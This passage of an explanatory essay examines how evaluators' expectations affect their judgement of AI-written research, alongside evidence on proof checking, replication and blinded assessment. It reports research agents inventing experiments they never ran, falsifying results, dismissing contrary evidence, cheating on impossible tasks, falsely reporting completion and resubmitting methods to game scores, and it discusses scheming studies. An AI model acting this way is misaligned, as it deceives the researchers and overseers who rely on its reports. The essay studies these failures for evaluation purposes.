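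In about half of the sessions where a false answer contradicted a correct belief, the person gave up the correct belief, which also casts doubt on the idea that people automatically examine unwelcome claims more carefully. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), which used more than 60,000 before-and-after measurements of people's beliefs, found that strong beliefs barely changed when an AI's recommendation confirmed them but changed more when it contradicted them. Part of this difference is unavoidable, since someone who is already 98% sure has little room to become surer. Still, an AI that disagrees with people can apparently either persuade them or make them more wary.

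Professionals may be less willing to change their minds. In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) gave mental health professionals and psychology students advice from a mock AI about how to assess patients. Participants were more willing to accept advice that matched their own diagnosis, and those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical of advice that didn't. This could be sensible, since a reviewer can also reasonably put some extra trust in an expected result. The study measured trust and acceptance, so it doesn't show whether participants would have overlooked a fault in advice they agreed with.

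### Experts who audited AI-written papers

The largest set of expert judgements of AI-written papers concerns the 166 papers from the Fully Automated Research System (FARS). Its developers, Tang, Sun and colleagues, describe the reviews in *FARS* (2026). They advertised for volunteers and chose 88 people from 583 applicants, all of whom had reviewed papers before. Of those chosen, 55 wrote 282 usable reviews covering 140 of the papers.

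The reviewers gave the papers an average rating of 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 10, where 6 was the threshold for acceptance. No reviewer rated any paper above 6. Sixteen papers averaged 6, but 14 of those had only one reviewer. On a separate four-point scale, the papers scored higher for presentation (2.5) than for soundness (2.2) or contribution (2.0).

Reviewers also had to compare each paper with its code, experiment logs and raw output, which ordinary peer reviewers rarely get in full. They formally reported an integrity problem, such as invented results, in 47 reviews (17%), covering 39 papers (28%).

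| Problem | Reviews that mentioned it | Of these, reviews that also reported a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Biased or flawed experimental design | 64 | 22 |
| Contradictory statements or numbers | 37 | 19 |
| Methods or baselines that don't exist or don't match the code | 22 | 20 |
| Fabricated or untraceable results | 21 | 16 |
| Invented or misused citations | 16 | 13 |

Reports of violations were more common in reviews with low ratings. They appeared in 10 of the 23 reviews that rated a paper 0 and in 1 of the 50 that rated a paper 6. Tang and colleagues conclude that integrity problems are concentrated in the weakest papers.

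They may be right, but the same people rated and audited the papers, so there are other explanations. Finding invented results could have led a reviewer to give a paper 0. Reviewers who liked a paper may also have spent less time checking its logs, much as Mahoney's referees more often missed a mistake in a paper they agreed with. One of the better-rated papers received ratings of 6, 6 and 4, and one of its three reviewers raised concerns about the underlying records. Having one person rate the papers and another audit them would show whether the better-rated papers had fewer problems in their records.

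The 28% probably underestimates the share of papers with integrity problems, because reviewers could easily have missed some. The 47 reports covered 39 papers, so at most eight papers had a second reviewer who reported a violation, although many papers had only one reviewer. Other reasons for caution are that reviewers picked their own papers, about three quarters of the reviews involved some help from a language model, two of the system's developers are also listed as reviewers, and no one recorded what the reviewers expected each paper to find.

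### Faults that readers of the paper can't see

No second group of experts reviewed the FARS papers without the code and logs, so we can't say how many problems the extra material revealed. But even a perfect reader clearly could not have found some types of fault from the paper alone.

Jr. AI Scientist, a system from the University of Tokyo, takes a published paper and its code, tries to improve the method, and writes a new paper about the result. Its developers compared three of these papers with the code and result files in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025). Although its instructions forbade it, the system had described some additional experiments that it never ran. The main results were real, and the invented experiments were in the supporting analyses, where readers are less likely to look closely.

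The review process led to some of the invented experiments. When an AI reviewer criticised a draft during development for having too few ablation studies (experiments that remove one part of a method to see whether it matters), the system often invented some, and its review score rose. Telling it not to invent data wasn't enough, so the developers also gave it a detailed, well-organised summary of the experiments it had actually run. Even that didn't eliminate the problem.

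Approval from a reviewer who sees only the text can make a paper worse. For one of the three topics, Miyai and colleagues found that papers with higher scores from an AI reviewer contained more false numbers and claims than the paper they had chosen themselves. The system was giving reviewers what they had asked for, although its goal wasn't to confirm anyone's scientific beliefs.

Another fault was in the code for a task that involved telling familiar kinds of images from unfamiliar ones. The test program fed in the images in batches that were either all familiar or all unfamiliar, and the system adjusted each image's score using the average of its batch. The average revealed which type of batch the image came from, so the method seemed to improve when it hadn't. Miyai and colleagues say an expert in the field would see immediately that this is invalid, but the expert would need to know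 how the code formed the batches.

A paper can also be misleading because of what happened before the reported experiment. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that reported a hypothesis as refuted because no model exceeded 85% accuracy on its simulated data. An earlier version of the simulation, with a stronger signal, had produced 100% accuracy. The agent considered whether its data might be unrealistically difficult, then dismissed the idea with irrelevant arguments. A reader could have criticised those arguments, but could learn only from the log that the agent had already seen the opposite result.

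| Fault | What an evaluator needs to find it |
|---|---|
| Different numbers for the same result in the abstract and a table | The paper |
| A claim that the figure doesn't support | The paper |
| A cited work that doesn't exist | The paper and a library search |
| A method that differs from the one the agent ran | The code |
| A false improvement caused by the test program | The code and knowledge of the field |
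| An experiment that the agent never ran | The logs or result files |
| An earlier run with the opposite result | The complete log |

The first three faults leave traces in the text, which an evaluator might overlook because she likes the conclusion. The last four leave none, so she would have to open the code and logs to find them, and she has no particular reason to do that if she is already satisfied with the paper.

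Weak reasoning also leaves detectable signs in a paper. *Science or Slop?* (2026) paired 390 AI-written papers with human-written papers on the same problems. Its best measure, which used features such as how the reasoning connects across a paper, identified the AI-written one in about 90% of pairs. However, recognising that an AI wrote a paper does not show what is wrong with it.

### The missing experiment

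No published experiment seems to have randomly varied whether an AI-produced result agrees with an expert's belief and then measured whether the expert finds an error. Mahoney varied the results, but his referees weren't reading AI-generated research. Rahman's team varied which side an AI took, but the participants were members of the public, and the only possible error was the answer itself. The FARS reviewers were experts reading AI-written papers, but nobody varied the results.

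Such an experiment would be fairly easy to design. Suppose epidemiologists disagree about whether night shifts or early-morning shifts raise blood pressure more. Researchers could prepare two versions of a report, one supporting each side. Each version would please some evaluators and annoy others, so the researchers could rule out that one is simply easier to criticise. Both versions would also report a difference, so a general preference for positive results would not interfere.

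A few weeks beforehand, the researchers ask each epidemiologist about a dozen open questions, including this one, and keep those who have a clear view. Each then reads a four-page report in which night shifts come out worse or, with the labels swapped, early-morning shifts do. The researchers decide at random whether the result agrees with the reader's view. They also decide at random whether the cover page attributes the work to a research agent or to a human team, because the label alone may change how people read it. There are then four groups:

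| | Labelled as AI work | Labelled as human work |
|---|---|---|
| Result agrees with the evaluator | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Result disagrees with the evaluator | Group 3 | Group 4 |

All four versions contain the same planted error. For example, the methods section could describe three readings from each of 2,000 employees, while the results table treats the 6,000 readings as if they came from 6,000 different people. This error makes the result look more certain than it is, whichever shift comes out worse, so the evaluator's opinion about shift work is no excuse for missing it. The researchers assign the results at random, so evaluators who receive a welcome result should know as much on average as those who don't, which solves the problem with the COVID-19 figures.

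The error has to be moderately hard to find, because the groups can't differ if everybody spots it or nobody does. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers and tested AI reviewers on them. The best system caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. People may find different errors difficult than AI reviewers do, but an inserted mistake is probably a safer first choice than an omission.

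The main outcome is whether the evaluator points out the planted error, as judged by someone who doesn't know which version the evaluator read. The researchers should also count complaints about things that aren't wrong, because an evaluator who dislikes a result might list twenty objections and hit the real error by luck rather than by careful reading.

The number of evaluators depends on how big a difference the researchers want to be able to detect. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of two groups that find the error, and p̄ is their average, the usual formula for the size of each group is

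n = (1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. If 25% of evaluators find the error when they like the result and 50% find it when they don't, the formula gives 58 evaluators per group. With 116 people in total, half seeing each label, the researchers could test whether agreement matters overall. With 58 in each of the four groups, or 232 people, they could test it separately for work labelled as AI-made.

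Testing whether agreement matters more for AI work than for human work requires a larger sample, because the test compares two differences. Even if agreement lowered detection from 50% to 25% for AI work and made no difference for human work, the experiment would need nearly 120 people per group, or about 470 in total. Subtle errors also require larger samples. With the detection rates from the antibiotics manuscript, about 8% and 17%, even the simplest comparison would need around 210 people per group.

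A second version could put the error in the code instead of the text and record whether each evaluator opens the file. This would show whether people who like a result don't open the code, or open it and still miss the error. Requiring everyone to open the code would only help in the first case.

Recruiting enough experts looks possible, at least in AI research. The open call for FARS reviewers attracted 503 people with reviewing experience, who each volunteered to read several papers.

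## Which AI results leave room for the evaluator's expectation

An evaluator's expectation can affect her decision only if checking the result requires judgment. If a research agent reports the two prime factors of a large number, anyone can check them by multiplying. To evaluate a finding that night work damages health, though, she has to decide whether the data are good enough, whether the comparison is fair and what counts as damage, and her opinion about night work can influence each of these decisions.

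*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) places research tasks on a range from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks have clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, so reasonable experts may disagree.

| What the agent reports | What can settle it | What the evaluator still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
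| A formal proof | A program that checks every step | Whether the theorem says what people think it says |
| A number calculated from a dataset | Running the analysis again | Whether it was the right analysis |
| An effect in one group of people | A new study of other people | Whether the new study was a fair test |
| A broad conclusion, such as "this AI is safe to release" | No agreed test | Nearly everything |

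Agents also do worse on tasks that need more judgement. In *DISCERN*, Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 203 life-science tasks. The agents scored perfectly in 60.8% of attempts to check data, 34.2% of attempts to analyse it and 0.6% of attempts to propose hypotheses. Some of this drop comes from the marking, since a perfect hypothesis needed full marks for novelty as well as for evidence and reasoning. The average score of the best model, GPT-6 Astra, fell only from 86 to 73.

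### A proof that contradicted the experts

The ordinary way to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers (matrices) takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs only about n^2.81. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the lowest power of n that methods can get arbitrarily close to. It can't be below 2, because the answer has n² entries.

By 2024 mathematicians had lowered the best known exponent for matrix multiplication to about 2.371, and many expected the true value to be 2, according to Maier (2026) in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes that he often heard colleagues express "extreme confidence" in 2, and that he doubted it only because he knew of no strong argument either way.

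In October 2026 OpenAI published a faster method for multiplying matrices, which showed that the exponent ω is at most 9/4. People soon checked this result in the traditional way. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, gave an independent proof, and Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, gave another that works in more number systems. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) showed that this kind of argument could never get below 9/4, but left open whether another kind could. In November OpenAI released a 111-page AI-written paper proving that none can, so ω is exactly 9/4.

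Someone confident that ω is 2 would have had good reason to suspect a mistake somewhere in those 111 pages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful first reading passes 90% of correct proofs and 10% of faulty ones. If two readers check the proof equally well and both pass it, one who gave the claim a 5% chance beforehand should now be about 32% sure of it, while one who gave it a 50% chance should be 90% sure.

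A proof checker removes almost all of this disagreement. OpenAI also wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which every step must follow from the axioms or earlier steps by fixed rules. A small program called the kernel applies these rules to accept or reject each step, regardless of how plausible the theorem seems. If a faulty proof had a one in a million chance of being accepted, both readers should end up more than 99.99% sure.

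Kernels can have bugs, so it helps to use more than one. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes rebuilding the 257,771-line proof and checking it with two kernels written in different programming languages, both of which accepted it. The proof had no missing steps and used only Lean's three standard axioms.

### What people still have to judge about a formal proof

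The kernel doesn't check whether the theorem means what its readers think it means. If someone had written a definition of "method" that left some multiplications uncounted by mistake, Lean could have accepted a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Maier read the file that states the 9/4 theorem and found it short and readable. It lists the operations a method may use, counts one unit for each and defines the exponent from the total. An expert can check this file in far less time than it would take to read the proof.

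A formal statement can also be true for a trivial reason. The same paper contains a result about the size of circuits that test whether all the items in a list are different. If the formal definition accidentally ruled out every circuit that does the job, a statement that all such circuits must be large would be true but worthless. Go Check Yourself guarded against this by constructing a working circuit for every relevant list size and having Lean check it.

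People also need to know how much of the paper the formal proof covers. Maier points out that the Lean version leaves out division, which the written theorem allows. This makes little difference to the exponent, because Strassen showed in 1973 that methods can do without division in infinite number systems. The paper also gives a minimum number of multiplications and divisions for each size of matrix, which nobody has formalized.

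An evaluator who hears that "the paper has been checked in Lean" could easily extend her trust to the unformalized parts. In October OpenAI withdrew three unformalized manuscripts in algebraic geometry because of a sign error. Aaronson now assumes that any proof directly from OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless he learns otherwise. A good record supports this expectation about the source, but the record is strongest for proofs that a computer has checked.

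The checker also doesn't identify which results matter. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that nobody at OpenAI noticed that the result about lists was important until two outside researchers pointed it out. Presumably most readers were looking for the number 9/4.

### What a replication settles

Most sciences have no equivalent of the proof checker Lean, so researchers repeat each other's work. Running the original code on the original data shows whether it produces the reported number. Writing new code from the paper's description also shows whether the description is adequate. Only a study with new data can show whether the effect exists outside the original sample.

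Agents are getting good at the first two. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) reports that when agents tried to recreate social science results without the original code, their estimates had the same sign as the published ones in 75% to 91% of cases. Always guessing "positive" would have been right 68% of the time. The best and worst figures both came from GPT-5.4 running inside different agent software, so a mismatch with a published result may reflect the software more than the paper.

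Results are harder to reproduce with new data. Large projects run by people reproduced 36% of the results they tested in psychology and 61% in experimental economics, according to the survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). *ReplicatorBench* (2026) tests agents on 39 claims from the social and behavioural sciences without supplying the new data.

If an agent finds the blood pressure gap again in another hospital's records, chance and faults specific to the first dataset become much less likely explanations. But both studies could show the gap even if night work is harmless, for example because night workers smoke more at both hospitals. The epidemiologist still has to judge what causes the gap.

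A failed replication leaves the evaluator even more room to follow her expectation, because she can blame either the agent or the original study, depending on whether she liked the original result. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) explicitly declines to treat its agent's failures as evidence against the published work, which is sensible while agents still fail for reasons unrelated to whether the original result is correct. An evaluator could limit this freedom by first testing the agent on several well-established findings to learn how often it fails when the original is right.

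### Why repeated runs are not independent

Running an agent ten times is cheap, and ten matching reports look like ten replications. To see why they aren't, write the estimate from run i as

estimateᵢ = truth + b + eᵢ

Here b is the error that the model makes every time on this question, and eᵢ is the random error of one run. Averaging many runs shrinks the random part towards zero but does not change b. If the agent always drops people with incomplete medication records, averaging all ten runs will not remove any error this causes.

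Using different models helps less than one might hope. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough numerical estimates and found that different models tended to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. If ρ is the average correlation between errors, n answers are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With the measured correlation of 0.59, thirty estimates from different models are worth about 1.65. Even infinitely many would be worth only 1/0.59, or 1.7.

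Models that judge other models' work have the same problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to panels of AI judges on questions with known answers.

| Panel | Number of judges | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, each with two prompts (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 3.5 |
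| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 1.4 |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 2.2 |

When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. The three stronger models in Hossain's study were each right 91% to 93% of the time but made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. An evaluator who has heard from one of them therefore learns little from hearing the others agree. They are still the better panel, because their majority was right far more often than that of the ten weaker judges.

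Research gives agents more room to differ than these short questions do. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) found that agents analysing the same data disagreed about as much as human teams do. After the agents read the five top-rated reports, most of the disagreement disappeared. An evaluator who saw only the final reports might mistake the agreement for confirmation, much as physicists did with the many papers on N-rays.

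Disagreement between runs can be more informative than agreement. Miao and colleagues gave agents different personas and got opposing conclusions from the same data. Reading the reports wasn't enough to find the weak ones, since 86% passed an AI review of their methods and 78% passed review by a majority of human experts. Miao's team therefore uses many runs to map the range of plausible analyses and see where a given result falls. In one immigration study, 13.5% of the human analyses were among the most extreme 5% of that range. An evaluator could use this comparison to see whether her favourite result depends on unusual choices, although the range will also reflect any errors the agents share.

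### Research with no agreed test

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute write about alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. One popular plan is to have AI agents do a growing share of this research, including showing that the next generation of AI is safe. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this plan could produce a convincing but disastrously wrong safety assessment, even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage anything. Their argument has four premises.

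One argument starts from the claim that safety assessments require hard-to-supervise tasks, meaning fuzzy tasks on which people's judgement is systematically flawed. Developers can't give a powerful AI the chance to cause a catastrophe and see what it does, so they have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge what good results imply about real danger. Someone also has to combine many uncertain studies into a single probability.

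These tasks are clearly fuzzy, but it is less certain that people are systematically bad at them. Bowkis and colleagues point to nineteenth-century physicists, who widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether". This example shows that a whole field can be wrong, but it doesn't show how often that happens or whether people who assess AI safety tend to be too optimistic.

The next premise is that training on human approval concentrates an agent's errors where reviewers miss them. For example, research might contain 100 errors, of which reviewers would notice 50. If training removes 45 of the noticeable errors and none of the others, 55 remain, and reviewers would miss 50 of them. The research has improved, but reviewers would find five errors instead of 50 and may think it is ten times better.

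Bowkis and colleagues also suggest that reviewed AI research could end up with more errors than human research. This is a stronger claim, because it holds only if training adds hidden errors or leaves more of them than people would make. As evidence of current faults, they cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such a task 29% of the time. These results show that agents can mislead people when a task is too hard. But testers caught these cases, so the figures can't show how many errors go unnoticed.

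The third premise is that agents' errors are unfamiliar and correlated. For example, an agent might save a secret test of whether a model is scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal) in a file called "scheming_test.py", a name the model could see. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not think to check for it. Evidence from AI judges supports the claim that errors are correlated, but nobody has measured this correlation across whole bodies of safety research.

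Correlated papers can provide much weaker evidence than independent ones. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a new AI is scheming, and then reads ten reassuring papers. Each was certain to be reassuring if the AI is harmless and had a 50% chance of being reassuring if it is scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 1 in 4,000. If there is a 10% chance that all ten share a false assumption that would make them reassuring whether or not the AI is scheming, the chance falls only to about 1 in 40, and a hundred more papers with the same assumption would barely reduce it.

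Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI developers may not get a safe chance to learn from a mistake. Physicists gave up the aether after experiments contradicted it, and their mistake had done little harm in the meantime. If developers wrongly conclude that a powerful AI is safe, they may discover the error only after releasing it.

This premise is the most open to dispute, because developers can learn from the smaller failures of weaker systems. Bowkis and colleagues agree that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, but they doubt that lessons from weaker models will carry over to systems more capable than people. Nobody can test that directly yet, so an evaluator's general optimism or pessimism about AI is likely to decide their answer.

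They propose a way to test part of their argument. Researchers could give agents problems that people solved only after the agents' training data ended. The agents would have to make the same fuzzy judgements as in new research, but the researchers would already know the outcomes.

### Tests chosen in advance

Some alignment research is much easier to check. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to correct ten known faults in small language models, including deception and sycophancy. They chose the tests before the agents started, so nobody had to decide afterwards whether a method seemed promising.

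An agent first wrote a short paper describing its method, and the system froze the text before any results existed. A monitor compared the paper with the code. The agent then trained the model for about half an hour and sent it to a separate program, which scored it on three to five benchmarks. The agent knew which benchmarks these were, but it never saw the test questions and didn't know about another, hidden benchmark.

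The agents' top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten faults. The agents also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven faults for which people had submitted ideas. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favors the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' best result was the highest of roughly 150 attempts.

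Fixed tests still left some room to choose a convenient result. The monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance. This is the same as rerunning an analysis until it gives the expected answer, but it is easier to detect here because the system records every submission.

The tests may still not measure what matters. When agents worked on only one benchmark, their improvements didn't generalize, so a model can evidently get better at a test without getting better at what the test is supposed to measure. Using several benchmarks and a hidden one reduces this problem, but there is no benchmark for a fault that nobody has discovered. Chen and colleagues also say that all their evaluations are only proxies for how a model will behave in real use, and they didn't check whether the improvements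 survive extensive further training.

The study therefore shows that people can turn part of safety research into something a program can score, but it doesn't refute Bowkis and colleagues, whom it cites on the dangers of harder tasks. An evaluator's expectations can still influence which tests she picks and how much she thinks a good score proves. A developer who is sure her model is honest might choose an easy honesty test, but at least she has to choose it before she knows the score.

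### The lesson from ape-language research

Expectations can also make evaluators too ready to believe that an AI is dangerous. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". Her admirers took this as a name she had invented, although she could have been pointing out the water and the bird separately. The researchers had no agreed criterion for language and seldom worked out how often impressive combinations would occur by chance. Some had also raised the animals like children.

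The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim, would one day interpret for wild chimpanzees. But his recordings of Nim's sessions showed that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see, much as Clever Hans's questioners had done. One of Nim's longest "sentences" had sixteen signs, which mostly repeated a request for an orange.

Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in studies of scheming. In one famous story, GPT-4 deceived a worker on the website TaskRabbit into solving a puzzle meant to keep out bots. People who repeat it often omit that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model. In another study, a model gave wrong answers to questions about dangerous topics after researchers told it to. This could show a worrying ability to hide knowledge, or equally that models follow instructions.

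One suggested check is to imagine the same experiment with a harmless story. If a model is instructed to recommend one dessert, then reads that another is better and sometimes recommends that one, nobody would be alarmed. If the options are instead staying switched on and shutting down, the same inconsistency looks like an attempt to survive.

Summerfield and colleagues make a stronger case for their criticism of the experiments than for their explanation of the flaws. They suggest that researchers who worry about AI may over-interpret its behaviour, but they didn't test this, for instance by asking worried and unworried researchers to judge the same transcripts. They also accept that the comparison with apes has limits, because AI systems are improving quickly and a slow, careful study may arrive too late to be useful.

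Summerfield and colleagues argue that high stakes don't make the evidence of scheming any stronger, which is their answer to anyone who would rather raise a false alarm than miss a real case. MacCoun made a similar point about errors with unequal consequences. Their recommended remedies include control conditions and counting how often a behaviour occurs. Both are much easier with an AI than with a chimpanzee, because researchers can run the same model a thousand times and change one sentence of its instructions.

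## Hiding the experimental condition from the person who scores the outcome

When no program can score an outcome, a person has to, and she may be more generous to the treatment she believes in. Blinded outcome assessment prevents this by hiding the experimental condition (drug or placebo, new method or old) until she has finished scoring.

*Stop Fooling Yourself! (Diagnosing and Treating Confirmation Bias)* (Born, 2024), a tutorial for neuroscientists, describes a study in which a false description of the animals was enough to bias the scores. Researchers asked 157 veterinary students to record friendly and hostile interactions between pigs in two videos, and told them that one video showed pigs from an especially sociable line. The videos showed the same footage, but one copy was mirrored and slightly changed in brightness. The students recorded more friendly interactions and fewer hostile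 ones among the "sociable" pigs. Unlike the students who trained Rosenthal's rats, they never touched the animals, so the difference can only have come from what they saw or wrote down.

### From allocation to the release of the key

Born explains the procedure using an example of 20 mice, half of which receive a drug and half a harmless salt solution. The procedure requires a trusted colleague who has no other part in the experiment.

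| Stage | The colleague | The experimenter |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation | Assigns ten mice at random to each group and hides the list | Doesn't see the list |
| Coding | Labels each syringe with the number of one mouse and mixes them up | Fills ten syringes with the drug and ten with salt solution |
| Scoring | Keeps the list hidden | Injects the mice and records each score next to the mouse's number |
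| Release | Tells the analyst which mice belong together, and names the drug group only after the analysis | Learns which group got the drug |

The allocation has to be random because the mice that are easiest to catch may also be the least healthy. Tossing a coin for each mouse would produce two groups of exactly ten less than 18% of the time, so the colleague divides the mice into blocks of four and randomly assigns two from each block to each group.

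Each mouse also needs its own number. If the labels were only "A" and "B", the experimenter would know which ten mice were in each group and might score them alike. Correctly guessing one mouse's condition would also reveal the condition of the other nineteen.

Clinical trials have strict rules about who holds the key, the hidden list that matches codes to treatments. *Study protocol for a multicentre, randomised, double-blinded, placebo-controlled, multi-arm, multi-stage, trial* describes a test of two drugs for progressive multiple sclerosis in which only the pharmacists can see which treatment matches a patient's four-digit code. *Trichuris suis ova in relapsing-remitting multiple sclerosis and clinically isolated syndrome (TRIOMS)* describes a trial of pig whipworm eggs in which nobody releases the key until the database is locked, except in an emergency. Assessors who learned the key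 earlier could go back and "correct" a doubtful score. The trial also has one doctor treat the patients and another examine them, because the eggs often cause stomach upsets and a patient's complaints could reveal the treatment.

Bringing in a separate assessor is often the easiest way to blind a study when the patients and their doctors know the treatment. Kahan, Rehal and Cro (2015), in *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials*, examined 125 such trials from four leading medical journals and found that only 26% reported blinded assessment. The figure was 71% when an independent person assessed the patients and 24% when their own doctors or carers did.

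### A trial that scored every patient twice

A Canadian trial tested two treatments for multiple sclerosis. One group of patients received the drug cyclophosphamide through a drip, along with prednisone. A second group took cyclophosphamide by mouth with prednisone and had weekly plasma exchange, in which a machine replaces the liquid part of the blood. The third group had a sham plasma exchange and placebo medicines. At every assessment, two neurologists examined each patient, one who knew the treatment and one who did not.

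*The impact of blinding on the results* (Noseworthy, Ebers and colleagues, 2001, a reprint of their 1994 paper) compares scores from neurologists who knew the patients' treatments with scores from blinded neurologists. The unblinded neurologists rated patients who had plasma exchange as doing better at 6, 12 and 24 months, but the blinded neurologists' scores showed no benefit from either treatment. If the investigators had relied on the unblinded scores, they would have recommended a demanding treatment that didn't work.

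Differences in temperament are a poor explanation, because a generous neurologist would have scored all three groups higher. But the unblinded neurologists saw no benefit in the group with the drip, even though they knew those patients were also receiving real drugs. They may have expected more from plasma exchange, but we can't tell from the scores alone.

The patients' own beliefs don't seem to explain the false benefit. Among those who had plasma exchange or the placebo, the patients who correctly guessed their treatment did about as well as those who didn't.

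### How much difference blinding makes

To find out how often this happens, researchers pool many trials and calculate a ratio of odds ratios:

ROR = odds ratio without blinding / odds ratio with blinding

Here an odds ratio compares the odds of a bad outcome in the treated group with the odds in the control group, so a value below 1 means the treatment seems to help. An ROR below 1 means the treatment seems to help more when the assessors know who received it.

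*Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (2012) compared blinded and unblinded assessors who judged the same yes-or-no outcome in the same trials, such as whether a patient had improved. The ratio of the unblinded assessors' odds ratio to the blinded assessors' was 0.64, so the unblinded assessors exaggerated the odds ratio by 36%. The two groups typically agreed on 78% of patients, and misclassifying only about 3% of patients produced the exaggeration.

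Misjudging a few patients can change a trial's result because a treatment's effect is often a difference of only a few patients. Suppose 100 people get a useless drug, another 100 get a placebo, and 20 in each group get worse. The odds ratio for getting worse is 1. Now suppose an assessor who believes in the drug records three worsening drug patients as stable and three stable placebo patients as worse. The counts become 17 and 23, and the odds ratio falls to (17/83)/(23/77), or 0.69, so the drug appears to work because she misjudged 3% of the patients.

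Other ways of measuring the bias give very different results. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016) brought together 24 studies of how a trial's design affects its results. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 47 studies of blinding. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), known as the MetaBLIND study, compared blinded and unblinded trials of the same treatments. Its analysis of assessor blinding covered 397 trials.

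| Source | Comparison | Outcomes | Effect of not blinding assessors | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page and colleagues | Within trials | Subjective, yes or no | ROR 0.64 | 0.43 to 0.96 |
| Page and colleagues | Within trials | Subjective, on a scale | −0.23 standard deviations | −0.40 to −0.06 |
| Page and colleagues | Between trials | Subjective and objective | ROR 1.01 | 0.90 to 1.13 |
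| Moustgaard and colleagues | Between trials | Subjective | ROR 1.01 | 0.86 to 1.18 |
| Pitre and colleagues | Within trials | Yes or no | ROR 0.86 | 0.81 to 0.92 |
| Pitre and colleagues | Between trials | Yes or no | ROR 0.82 | 0.71 to 0.96 |

The −0.23 is a difference between standardised mean differences, which express a treatment's effect in standard deviations so that researchers can combine results from different scales. A negative figure means that the treatment looked better to unblinded assessors than to blinded ones.

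Moustgaard and colleagues looked only at subjective outcomes and also got 1.01, so Page's 1.01 doesn't seem to be explained by its inclusion of outcomes such as death, which an assessor can hardly misjudge. Moustgaard's estimate rose slightly as the outcomes became more subjective, from 0.94 to 1.10. Bias from unblinded assessors would be expected to lower it, but the estimates were too uncertain to support much of a conclusion.

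The type of comparison probably matters more. When blinded and unblinded assessors work within one trial, they judge the same patients, so little differs between them except whether they know who got the treatment. Separate trials have different patients and may also differ in other ways, such as the dose. If the blinded trials of a drug used a higher dose, the drug would work better in them, which could hide the exaggeration in the unblinded trials.

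Careless research is a less convincing explanation for a figure near 1. In MetaBLIND, trials with blinded assessors were also better at concealing the next patient's allocation from the people enrolling patients, which should make the unblinded trials' results look more exaggerated.

But mistakes about who was blinded could shrink the measured difference between blinded and unblinded trials. Papers often omit who was blinded, so Moustgaard and colleagues sometimes had to infer it from phrases like "double blind", and they counted unclear cases as unblinded. If a quarter of the trials in each category belonged in the other, the measured difference would be about half the true one.

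Comparisons within trials could exaggerate the amount of bias in an ordinary trial. Few researchers pay for two assessments of every patient, and those who do may have had good reason to expect bias.

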